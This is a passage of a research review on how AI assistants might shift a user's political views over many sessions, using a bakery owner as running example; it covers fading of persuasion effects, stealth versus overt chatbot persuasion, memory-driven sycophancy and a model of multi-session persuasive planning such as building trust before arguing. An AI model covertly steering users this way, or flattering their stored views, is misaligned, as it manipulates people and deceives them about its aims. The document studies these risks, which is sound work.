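The bakery owner could start at 25 on a 0–100 scale of support for a higher minimum wage and finish at 66. Four weeks after the last session, she would have drifted back to about 41. More sessions would add little, because her total gain can never exceed e/(1 − r), or 49 points. Near that limit, she would lose about as much each week as the next conversation adds.

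The disagreement over the British figure makes fairly little difference to the total. It is 39 points if 36% of the opinion change persists over four weeks, and 47 points using Rand's "around half".

### Why 41 points is too many

For these values of e and r, 41 points is an upper bound if later sessions are no more persuasive than the first and don't make earlier changes last longer. It isn't a forecast, because the formula assumes the eighth conversation about wages works as well as the first.

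In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. An assistant would struggle to keep up that rate over eight conversations, because it would need nearly 300 different claims about the minimum wage. It would soon have to repeat itself or turn to weaker evidence, and repetition can also provoke resistance.

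Suppose each session has only a fraction *d* of the previous session's effect. The total then becomes

E = e(rⁿ − dⁿ) / (r − d)

whenever d and r differ. With e and r as before:

| Each session's effect, relative to the one before | Largest total reached | Total after eight sessions | Left four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 points (session 8) | 41 points | 16 points |
| 90% | 27 points (session 6) | 26 points | 10 points |
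| 80% | 20 points (session 4) | 16 points | 7 points |
| 50% | 13 points (session 2) | 5 points | 2 points |

If each conversation has 20% less effect than the last, the total change in opinion peaks after four weeks and then shrinks, because new conversations no longer make up for the fading. If the effect halves each time, the bakery owner is closer to her original view after eight conversations than after one.

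People who have already changed their opinion also have less room to move further. In the 2025 experiments, participants who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Suppose the assistant can move the bakery owner at most 40 points in total, and each conversation closes a quarter of the remaining distance. The first conversation still moves her 10 points, but later ones have less distance left to close, so the original formula applies with 0.75r in place of r. After eight sessions, her total shift is 24 points.

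Changed opinions probably fall back quickly at first and then slowly, rather than by the same share every week. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

If 60% of each shift disappeared within days and the rest lasted for the next few months, eight sessions would move the bakery owner 38 points, close to the 41 under steady fading. But four weeks after the last session, she would still be 32 points from her original view, compared with 16 under steady fading.

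Repeated conversations could also change opinions more than the formula predicts. Sheen suggests that discussing a subject several times may help a new opinion last, which would raise r with each session. An assistant that has learned which arguments work on the bakery owner might also shift the owner's opinion by more than 10 points in a later conversation. However, 10 points is the effect of a conversation devoted entirely to one issue. An assistant that slips the case for higher wages into advice about a job advertisement would start with a much smaller e, and in the eight-week field experiment stealth persuasion moved opinions by only about 1 point in total.

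Researchers can ask for people's opinions immediately before and after every session. The answer before a session shows how much of the earlier change has lasted, and the difference between the two answers shows how much the new conversation added.

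## What weeks of repeated conversations did to opinions

Three experiments have followed people who returned to a chatbot over several weeks. In one, Italians discussed a single subject with a chatbot every week. In another, a chatbot corrected people's judgments of news stories for a month. In the third, which was much larger, a chatbot added political arguments to the everyday help it gave people over eight weeks.

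### Four weekly conversations on one subject

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, report on Talk2AI, an experiment they ran in Italy in spring 2025. Each participant talked to the same language model about the same topic once a week, four times in all. The topic was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and the model was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3 or a small model from Mistral. Each session had four steps:

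1. Participants answered questions about their personality, their trust in language models and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking.
2. They wrote at least 50 words on where they stood on the topic.
3. They exchanged ten messages each way with the model.
4. They rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100 and estimated how far the conversation had changed their views. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

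People's convictions changed little over the four sessions. This is only weak evidence that the conversations had no effect, because there was no control group of people who didn't talk to a model. The question about conviction also measures opinion only indirectly. For example, the bakery owner could come to support a higher minimum wage and still think she had argued well against it.

The website also made it easy to object. In the first three rounds of each conversation, it offered ready-made replies that asked for more detail, asked whether the model was sure, or began "What you wrote is incorrect because". Participants could write their own instead. They had reason to object to some messages, since an automated classifier found fallacious reasoning in about one in six, from models and humans alike. Most assistants don't suggest objections to their own answers, so people's convictions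 might change more in ordinary use.

Some people did report changing their minds, and they tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy effortful thinking. Participants' characteristics and behaviour together accounted for about a third of the variation in reported opinion change. These findings don't establish the title's claim that language models can persuade only susceptible people. Agreeable people may be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation changed their mind. Trust could also be partly a result of persuasion. Participants answered the trust questions before every session, so an impressive first conversation could have raised their later scores.

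The researchers invited 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four sessions and 770 provided usable data. People who dislike talking to chatbots were probably less likely to finish, so the results best describe people willing to return.

### A month of help with fake news

A chatbot can repeatedly correct someone's beliefs without making them better at judging new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three rounds over a month. In each round, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine exchanges and judged it again. The chatbot, which could search the web, argued against wrong judgments and reinforced correct ones. Afterwards, participants judged new items without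 help.

The chatbot improved people's accuracy by 21% on average while they used it. But when they judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mainly because they got worse at spotting fakes. Rani and colleagues interpret this decline as growing dependence on the AI.

The evidence that the chatbot harmed participants' ability to spot fake news is weak. All 67 people used it, so the researchers can't rule out that participants got bored or that the later items were harder. Unaided accuracy, measured before each round's conversations, also did not change significantly, and it should have fallen if participants had lost this ability. A safer conclusion is that they gained no lasting skill from a month of successful corrections.

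That still matters for long-term persuasion. If the assistant talks the bakery owner out of a false report that higher wages closed hundreds of bakeries, but she is no better at judging the next report, she may ask the assistant again, which gives it another chance to influence her. Relying on the chatbot was sensible in the experiment because the researchers had tested it on 55 news items and removed the six it got wrong, but someone who uses a slanted assistant has no such protection.

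### Eight weeks of arguments inside everyday use

Kalla's field experiment is the closest to the bakery owner's situation. It was also preregistered, meaning that the plan was on record before the results were known. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The *stealth* group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the participant's existing view without revealing its aim.
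- The *control* group used the same kind of chatbot without the modification.
- The *overt* group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, less than a tenth of the 0.36 SD from the single overt conversation.

The comparison probably overstates the overt conversation's advantage somewhat. That conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade if Kalla measured attitudes soon afterwards, whereas some of the stealth arguments were weeks old. But if roughly 40% of the overt conversation's effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect would still be about 0.14 SD, four times the stealth effect.

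Kalla's abstract does not give the margin of error, the model or how often the policy came up. That frequency matters most for explaining the small effect, because a chatbot that argues for a policy only when the subject comes up may rarely argue for it.

### How exposure limits persuasion

Chen, Kalla and colleagues divide political persuasion into two steps: people must first receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments all but guarantee the first step. In the immigration experiment that PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes, for example, researchers assigned people to watch a three-minute video of a teacher or talk to a chatbot that argued for the policy. In everyday use, the total effect depends on three quantities:

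total effect ≈ times the topic arises × share of those times the user engages × change per engagement

Suppose the bakery owner has 40 sessions with her assistant in eight weeks, and wages come up in two of them. In one, she is in a hurry to post a job advertisement and skips the passage about pay. In the other, she reads it and thinks about it. If that moves her by 0.18 SD, half as much as Kalla's overt conversation moved people, her total is

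2 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.18 SD

On a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25 points, this is 4.5 points.

Concealing a chatbot's intent seems to make it less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants chose a promoted product about 61% of the time when the chatbot promoted products without restrictions, and 40.7% of the time when the researchers told it to conceal its intent. The rate fell by about a third, but some participants would have chosen a promoted product anyway, so the chatbot's effect fell by more than a third.

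Being open about persuasion seems to weaken it much less. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning shoppers about the promotion lowered the rate only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on conspiracy beliefs, found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. A stealth persuader is probably less effective because it has to hold back its arguments.

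Kalla's average of 0.034 SD is about a fifth of the bakery owner's 0.18. It would fit an experiment in which one participant in five had a single engagement like hers and the rest had none. But very different combinations would produce the same average:

| Times the topic arose per user | Share the user engaged with | Change per engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.17 SD | 0.034 SD |
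| 2 | 50% | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD |
| 8 | 50% | 0.0085 SD | 0.034 SD |

If the topic arose only 0.4 times per user, the arguments worked well but people rarely encountered them. A company could then get a much larger effect by having its assistant find a reason to mention wages every week. With eight mentions, the bakery owner would engage four times. Even if only 40% of each change lasted a month, she would end up about 0.39 SD from her original view, slightly further than one overt conversation would move her. This assumes later arguments work as well as the first and that she doesn't get annoyed.

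If the topic already came up eight times, the arguments barely worked, and mentioning wages more often would add little. Both explanations fit the published average, but they have opposite implications for how dangerous a pushier assistant would be. Conversation logs could show which is closer to the truth.

Individual users may also have differed a lot from the average. The opinions of a tenth of the participants could have moved by 0.34 SD while the others' didn't move at all. People who employ staff are likely to ask about pay more often than most, so the bakery owner could be in that tenth.

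### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing for the kind of persuasion he tested, since the effect of one overt conversation (0.36 SD) was ten times that of eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

His conclusion is less secure for subjects that come up more often. Most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with any particular economic policy, but someone who asks which laptop to buy has already raised the subject a seller cares about. The same goes for someone who asks about a medical treatment, or about the candidates in the week before an election. For such questions, a survey experiment may be a fairly good guide to exposure, although paid participants may be more attentive than ordinary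 users.

Using an experimental chatbot may also have limited the effect. Participants might have kept using their usual assistant for the questions that mattered most to them, so the experimental one would have had fewer chances to change their minds and less of their trust. A commercial assistant could be harder to avoid, and its developer could have it raise a subject unprompted.

People may use an assistant for years rather than eight weeks, but the effect would not necessarily grow much larger. If none of the change faded, it would reach about 0.22 SD after a year at the same rate. If only 40% of each change remained after a month, the total would level off near 0.04 SD. Evidence on political opinions favours the lower figure, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of an effect remained after about ten months, so the total could be somewhat higher.

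A very small effect could matter if it reached enough people. Among 10 million users, Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion would mean 100,000 more people on one side of a yes/no question, enough to decide a close referendum. But the effect would have to be real, which is hard to establish with an experiment of this size. It would also have to carry over to voting and not be offset by competing assistants.

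Survey experiments remain useful for estimating how far people's opinions move once they engage. Readers overestimate the risk when they treat that estimate as the effect on everyone who uses a chatbot.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

A campaign that wants to persuade voters openly has to get them to talk. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns tried to do this with AI-powered text messages. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, which sent 23,000 texts. About 400 recipients, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, reported more than 3 million texts and over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

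Even a persuasive chatbot can do little when so few people reply. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one respondent in 25 switched their stated vote. Parsi's chatbot had 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, so at the same rate it would have won over 16 people. The true number could easily be lower, since some of those who replied may already have supported him.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and an hour of texting can include long gaps between messages. Tadepalli attributes the figure to the same campaign as the 1.7% response rate, but Santalucia was describing his firm's conversations.

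This kind of persuasion can be inexpensive even when few people respond. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. When messages are cheap, a campaign can tolerate most recipients ignoring them, but it still persuades only a small number of people.

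Campaigns can also use a first conversation to decide whom to contact again. Convos.ai, another vendor, rates each voter's support from 0 to 100 and passes the score to the campaign. Parsi's team planned to follow up the chatbot's conversations with calls from human volunteers, and Parsi phoned voters whom the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. If one of those calls changed a voter's mind, the chatbot would have contributed without doing the persuading itself.

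These response rates are a poor guide to persuasion by everyday assistants. Parsi's campaign contacted people who had not asked to hear from it, whereas the bakery owner opens her assistant several times a week because she needs something. The assistant already has her attention, and the main obstacle to persuading her is that she rarely wants to talk about wages.

### The missing evidence of persuasion in the wild

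Tadepalli argues that if AI persuaded people as well in ordinary life as in experiments, the results should be visible by now. He points to the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, so a strong effect should have helped them beat their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

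Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. The report documented five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. None scored above 2. His explanation is that people are easier to persuade in experiments, because participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly.

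Other evidence supports his view that people are hard to reach. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) forecasts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

But the midterms are a poor test of conversational persuasion. The $187 million paid for advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections. According to CNA, many of them altered real footage or showed scenes too absurd to believe, and voters may have found them manipulative. Campaigns did use some chatbots, but the effect of even 35,000 conversations could hardly be detected in a national result when tens of millions of people vote.

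The comparison with the polls is weak evidence even about the advertisements. Nobody knows whether Republicans would have done even worse without them. If the advertisements changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already include the change and there would be no late swing.

Successful covert persuasion is also harder to find than visible failures. OpenAI could report only the operations it detected, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may have gone unnoticed. This is a reason to be cautious about Tadepalli's conclusion, but it isn't evidence of large hidden effects.

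Tadepalli limits his argument to politics and social media, and none of his examples involves an assistant someone has used for months. Kalla's experiment is better evidence about that case, because it had a control group and the researchers knew which participants were given the persuasive chatbot.

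## How memory carries influence from one session to the next

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. When it appears to remember something about a user, other software has saved that information and added it to the text the model receives. What that software saves determines how months of conversation can affect the next answer.

### From a remark to a later answer

Suppose that in week two the bakery owner asks for help with the staff rota and mentions that her best baker has left for a competitor who pays more. In week eight she asks about a job advertisement that nobody has answered. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe the parts of a memory system that connect the two sessions:

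1. *Extraction.* A language model reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "best baker left for a competitor who pays more". According to Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, ChatGPT can do this after every message, whereas Claude does it at the end of a session.
2. *Storage.* The software saves the notes. Some products keep plain text, some link the facts in a network, and some add details such as the period for which a fact holds.
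3. *Retrieval.* When a new question arrives, the software either searches for notes related to it or simply takes all of them.
4. *Formatting.* The software puts the notes into the model's input, often as a bulleted list ahead of the question.

If the model can read the note, it may suggest putting the wage in the first line of the advertisement, because she lost her last baker over pay. Without the note, it would probably give her the same advice it gives everyone.

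Extraction loses information, which can slant later answers without anyone intending it. If the owner also said that the baker wanted to live nearer his mother, but the extraction step kept only the part about pay, the system will treat pay as the whole explanation in every later answer.

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which are details a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, from chat history, which lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations. In OpenAI's example, if a user once said they like Thai food, ChatGPT may consider this when they ask what to have for lunch. In 2026 OpenAI added a written summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a page that users can correct, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The same fact can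 be stored in several places, which OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists as the summary, saved memories, past chats, uploaded files and connected apps. According to the FAQ, deleting a chat may leave behind a memory saved from it.

Claude and Google's Gemini also carry information between sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that all three assistants usually load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. In that design, the note about the baker is present whether the owner asks about hiring or about a birthday cake, and the model has to determine whether the note is relevant.

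### What memory could add to persuasion

A system that remembers the baker can choose an argument for higher wages that fits the owner's experience. If it suggested a pay rise in week three, it can ask in week five how that went, and it is less likely to contradict itself. Consistency matters more when a chatbot invents a personal history, as the University of Zurich's accounts did on Reddit, because a user who returns for months has more chances to notice contradictions.

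Memory can also influence someone when nobody is trying to persuade them. If one of the notes says that the owner opposes a higher minimum wage, the model will see it whenever wages come up. A model prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, may then slant its answers to match her view. This would hinder a system trying to change her mind, but it could make her more certain of what she already believes.

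### Repeating the user's views back

Bensal and colleagues measured how much memory adds to sycophancy. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and morals, they had language models write a short conversation in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They fed the conversations into three commercial memory products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and then asked a model the questions, giving it the resulting notes. They defined sycophancy as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without context but got wrong, in line with the user's belief, once it had the notes.

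On the moral questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it had the full transcript of the earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had Mem0's notes instead. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 1.6% and 40.2%. The transcripts contained the same mistaken beliefs, so seeing those beliefs was not enough to cause the higher rates. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to keep what the user claimed and discard the context that corrected it.

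GPT-5.2's rate never rose above 4% on science and medicine. A stored moral view may look like a preference the assistant should respect, unlike a mistake about chemistry. The minimum wage is partly a question of values, so the bakery owner's case is probably closer to the moral questions.

What happened in the earlier conversation also made a large difference. These are the sycophancy rates on the moral questions:

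| Earlier conversation | Full transcript | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user's mistaken view | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant pushed back, user did not give way | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant pushed back, user admitted the mistake | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Pushback from the assistant helped with Zep and MemOS but hardly at all with Mem0, whose notes mostly left out what the assistant said. A retraction by the user helped with all three systems. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries that covered both speakers, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall.

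The effect of retractions suggests that memory could make persuasion last. If the assistant persuades the bakery owner in week two and she says so, her new opinion goes into the notes, and later answers may lean towards it. In the British experiments, only about 40% of the change in opinion remained after a month, but those participants had no assistant that kept agreeing with their new view. This is a hypothesis, since Bensal and colleagues tested models' answers, not people's opinions.

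Their memory stores were also unrealistically small. On the moral questions, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes, so the mistaken belief was almost all the model knew about the user. Pulipaka and colleagues used fuller profiles, with 4 to 16 memories each. In 200 of their test cases, the memories included one of the user's beliefs or traits, and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases.

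We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any one of three replies was bad. Under that rule, a model whose replies each had an independent 50% chance of failing would fail 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³). The benchmark is better evidence that memory can trigger sycophancy in many models than of how often it does.

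The problem is hard to remove because filtering out memories that lead to sycophancy can also filter out useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories similar enough in meaning to the question. The strictest setting cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a memory that the answer needed rose from 20% to 97%. The bakery owner would get fewer answers that flattered her politics, but her assistant would often fail to take into account that she runs a bakery, even when the answer depended on it.

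### Political answers with memory on and off

Both benchmarks rely on invented users, but Princeton CITP compared answers with memory on and off in its pre-election study of 160 real ChatGPT users. A browser extension asked each question four times per account, twice in each setting. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, and the repeats let the researchers separate the effect of memory from that variation. Two language models, which were not told which answers had used memory, then rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

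Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 SD on average, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Compared with answers given without memory, 19% shifted by a point or more towards the user's party and 14% shifted by a point or more away from it. The average shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican figure could be due to chance. Only two answers recommended a candidate outright, and both were given with memory on.

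The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. With memory on, ChatGPT's sources leaned no further left or right and its tone towards the candidates stayed the same, but the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. Some of this may simply reflect relevance to the user, because an answer that focuses on the issues someone cares about will often favour the party that shares those concerns.

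The results are preliminary, and the researchers expect the numbers to change. The audit may also understate personalisation, because even with memory off the model can often see a user's full name and approximate location. More importantly, it measured how slanted the answers were, not how the slant affected readers. If a conversation designed to persuade moves people by about 10 points out of 100, a slant that a careful reader would struggle to notice should move them far less. Its most likely effect is to confirm people's existing views a little each time they ask.

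### Does knowing more about someone make a chatbot more persuasive?

Memory would be more worrying if it helped a system find the argument that works on a particular person. Experiments on *personalisation* (fitting an answer to what the system knows about the user) have produced conflicting results on how much it increases persuasion.

Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individual people. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on the role of teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, some read a message that GPT-4 had tailored using their answers at the start of the survey, and some had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4. All the approaches moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring had no statistically detectable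 added effect. The researchers also cite an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts that found little gain from tailoring, and work by others that found a significant gain.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, personalisation made opinions change more. The researchers assigned 266 people to read a fixed statement on a controversial topic, debate it with an ordinary chatbot, or debate it with one that had personal information about them. People's opinions barely moved overall, but they moved more with the personalised chatbot. The chatbot's position moved further than theirs, towards the view of the person it was debating, and personalisation increased that movement as well.

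These findings conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a small benefit from personalisation. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more, so they could have missed a 1-point gain, which would increase effects of 2.5 to 4 points by at least a quarter. The debate experiment had a much smaller sample. With three equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.42 SD or more, or 0.21 SD if people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well. Kalla's overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD in total, so the debate experiment can't give a precise estimate of what personalisation adds.

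We can't learn much about months of memory from either experiment. A survey can establish that the bakery owner is 46, votes conservative and owns a small business. A model can guess what such people tend to think about wages, but many of them will have different reasons from hers. Her best baker's departure, by contrast, bears directly on whether low pay is costing her money. After several weeks, a system might also have a record of which arguments she dismissed and which made her hesitate.

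DebunkBot answered each person's own evidence for a conspiracy theory, and its lasting effects suggest that this sort of personal detail may matter. But everyone in the persuasive condition got tailored answers, so the experiments didn't isolate how much the tailoring contributed. Jiang and colleagues found that opinions were most likely to shift in exchanges where participants told personal stories, and a chatbot with long-term memory can accumulate such stories. People who tell a chatbot about their lives may simply be more open to it, though.

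Personalisation experiments can also underestimate the effect of tailoring, because chatbots already tailor their replies in ordinary conversation. If the owner explains in her second message why she opposes a higher minimum wage, a chatbot with no stored information about her can answer that reason. Comparing it with a chatbot that also knows her age and politics measures only the effect of the extra facts.

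*Tailored to you* randomly assigned real memory, but its chatbot did not argue for a view. To measure how memory affects persuasion, researchers would need four groups of long-term users, one for each combination of a chatbot with or without memory and with or without an instruction to persuade. Memory helps persuasion if the instruction changes opinions more among users whose chatbot has memory than among those whose chatbot does not. Comparing only the two groups whose chatbots were told to persuade would be misleading, because memory might shift opinions by itself through sycophancy.

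### Two weeks with a companion that remembers

Remembering a fact is also easier than using it well. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 19 people used an emotional-support chatbot called PAIR for 14 days, for a total of 1,093 sessions. PAIR did not try to change anyone's opinions, but its memory contained much of what a long-term persuader would want. The memory began with an interview about each person's life, habits and worries. Every evening, a language model condensed the day into a note of up to 150 words on recurring concerns, corrections the user had made and how earlier suggestions had turned out. PAIR received that note in later conversations.

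Sometimes this worked well. One participant, who usually went straight home after work and felt inactive, started going to a café instead. PAIR later brought up the change and praised it. Another participant was surprised when PAIR recalled a small thing they had mentioned only once, a week or two earlier. Its average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7 between the first and second weeks. The study had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory, so the rise could equally reflect people getting used to PAIR. One participant couldn't tell whether PAIR had improved or she had become better at talking to it.

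Participants did not feel significantly better understood as the days went by, and PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant they felt did not become significantly more accurate. Two weeks with 19 people may be too little to detect a gradual gain, but the results are still a reason to doubt that a system understands someone better just because it has more notes about them.

### Wrong, stale and intrusive memories

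Twelve of the 19 participants described PAIR forgetting something they had told it, in one case between the morning and a later check-in on the same day. Six said it mixed up when events had happened or how they were connected. One said PAIR treated an event from three days earlier as current even after a correction, and another said it treated occasional activities mentioned in the first interview as regular habits. Nine said that their corrections did not last or that they eventually stopped correcting it.

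Errors like these would weaken a persuasive argument. If the bakery owner's best baker came back in week six, an argument in week eight that relied on his departure would remind her how little the assistant understands. Commercial systems have been improving. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT's score for staying accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and its score for factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and even at the 2026 scores, stale memories could still be common.

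Even a correct memory can distort an answer if it is irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues built another 200 cases with irrelevant stored facts, and these facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of them. As with their sycophancy cases, they had selected examples that tend to cause failures. Memories about education, for example, often affected answers about health. A user who asks about back pain and gets an answer that brings up her schooling can easily tell that the system is using stored information about her.

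A user may ask how an assistant knows a personal detail. So far the evidence comes from simulated users. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, gave some assistants five everyday facts about the user, such as where the user worked, without telling the model that played the user. When two of OpenAI's models played the user, 9.4% and 7.7% of their messages questioned where the assistant had learned a personal detail. Without memory, the figure was at most 1.4% for every model. Memory made little difference to how two other models treated the assistant when they played the user, so the reaction depends heavily on which model plays the user.

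Real users might ask less often than the simulated ones, who had no earlier sessions to look back on. The bakery owner had already told the assistant about her baker. She might be pleased that it remembered, and remembered details can make a relationship feel closer. But she can only react to a memory she notices. In the Princeton audit, memory shifted the emphasis of political answers without changing their tone, which would give a user very little to ask about.

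## How a system could follow a persuasive plan across sessions

An assistant that remembers why the bakery owner lost her best baker can use that fact whenever wages come up, even without a plan. An assistant follows a *persuasive plan* when it chooses today's message partly for its effect on later sessions. For example, it might avoid discussing wages in week two, when the owner is tired and irritable, because an argument then would make her harder to persuade in week five.

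### The decision problem

This is a *sequential decision problem*, in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. It has four parts:

- The *user's state* is what the owner believes about wages, how far she trusts the assistant and how strongly she resists. The assistant can't observe any of this directly.
- The *message* is what the assistant says, including whether it mentions wages at all.
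- The *reply* is evidence about her state, but often poor evidence. "Maybe you're right" could mean that she has changed her mind or that she wants to get back to the rota.
- The *reward* is the score that the system's training tries to raise, such as her support for a higher minimum wage after the last session.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a formal model of such problems. They write θ for the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and s for the rest of the situation. An action a can change both, with probability

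P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The score in this model depends on θ, so a system can raise it by giving users what they want or by changing what they want. Most models of this kind instead score actions by a fixed standard.

To choose between messages, a planner adds up two things:

value of a message = gain today + expected gain in later sessions

A system without a plan ignores the second term.

### Arguing every week or building trust first

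Suppose the assistant has eight sessions with the bakery owner. In each one it can either argue for a higher minimum wage or build trust by being useful. An argument moves her 2 points, or 4 points after three sessions spent building trust. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the choice of score matters.

| Plan | Sessions 1–3 | Sessions 4–8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue every time | 2 points each | 2 points each | 16 points |
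| Build trust, then argue | 0 points each | 4 points each | 20 points |

If training scores each session separately, it never selects the second plan. In the first session, arguing earns 2 points and helping with a tax return earns nothing, so training makes arguing more likely. The same happens in the second and third sessions, so the system never reaches the point where an argument earns 4 points. A score over the whole relationship can select the second plan, because the system gives up 6 points in the three quiet sessions but gains an extra 10 over the next five.

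Over n sessions, the second plan gains 4(n − 3) points and constant arguing gains 2n, so the second plan gains more only if there are more than six sessions. With eight sessions, it gains more only if trust raises the effect of an argument from 2 points to more than 3.2.

Waiting to argue has an advantage when the effects of arguments fade, because later arguments have had less time to wear off. If 40% of a change remains after four weeks, as in the British experiments, the owner ends the eighth weekly session about 8 points from her original view under constant arguing and about 13 points under the second plan.

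Even if training scores the whole relationship, it can reward the better plan only after the system has tried it. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill eight sessions with arguing or helping, and only four of them do better than arguing in all eight. With real users, each attempt would take two months. But a language model doesn't have to start from random choices, because its training text includes a great deal of advice about winning a customer's trust before selling. A company could also put the plan in the assistant's instructions.

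### Small requests before large ones

Salespeople and fundraisers used plans like this long before chatbots. In the *foot-in-the-door* technique, which the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested in 1966, someone agrees to a small request and later receives a larger one. One explanation is that people who have agreed once start to see themselves as supporters of the cause. Later research found a modest effect on average, though many experiments found none.

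An assistant might first suggest that the bakery owner look up what nearby bakeries pay, then that she raise one starting wage, and finally that she support a higher minimum wage. But the technique is meant to get people to act, and in the petition experiments its effects on actions and on opinions were only weakly linked, so she may agree to the first two steps without agreeing to the third.

### Persuading without working out what the other person thinks

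To tailor a plan to the bakery owner, a system has to find out what she knows and cares about. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, could do this in a conversation. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want.

The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affected three things, such as public trust in AI, which made nine facts in total, and the target didn't know four of them. Revealing two of those four would persuade the target, but revealing all four would lead it to choose another proposal the persuader didn't want. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the *revealed* version of the game, but had to ask or infer it in the *hidden*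 version.

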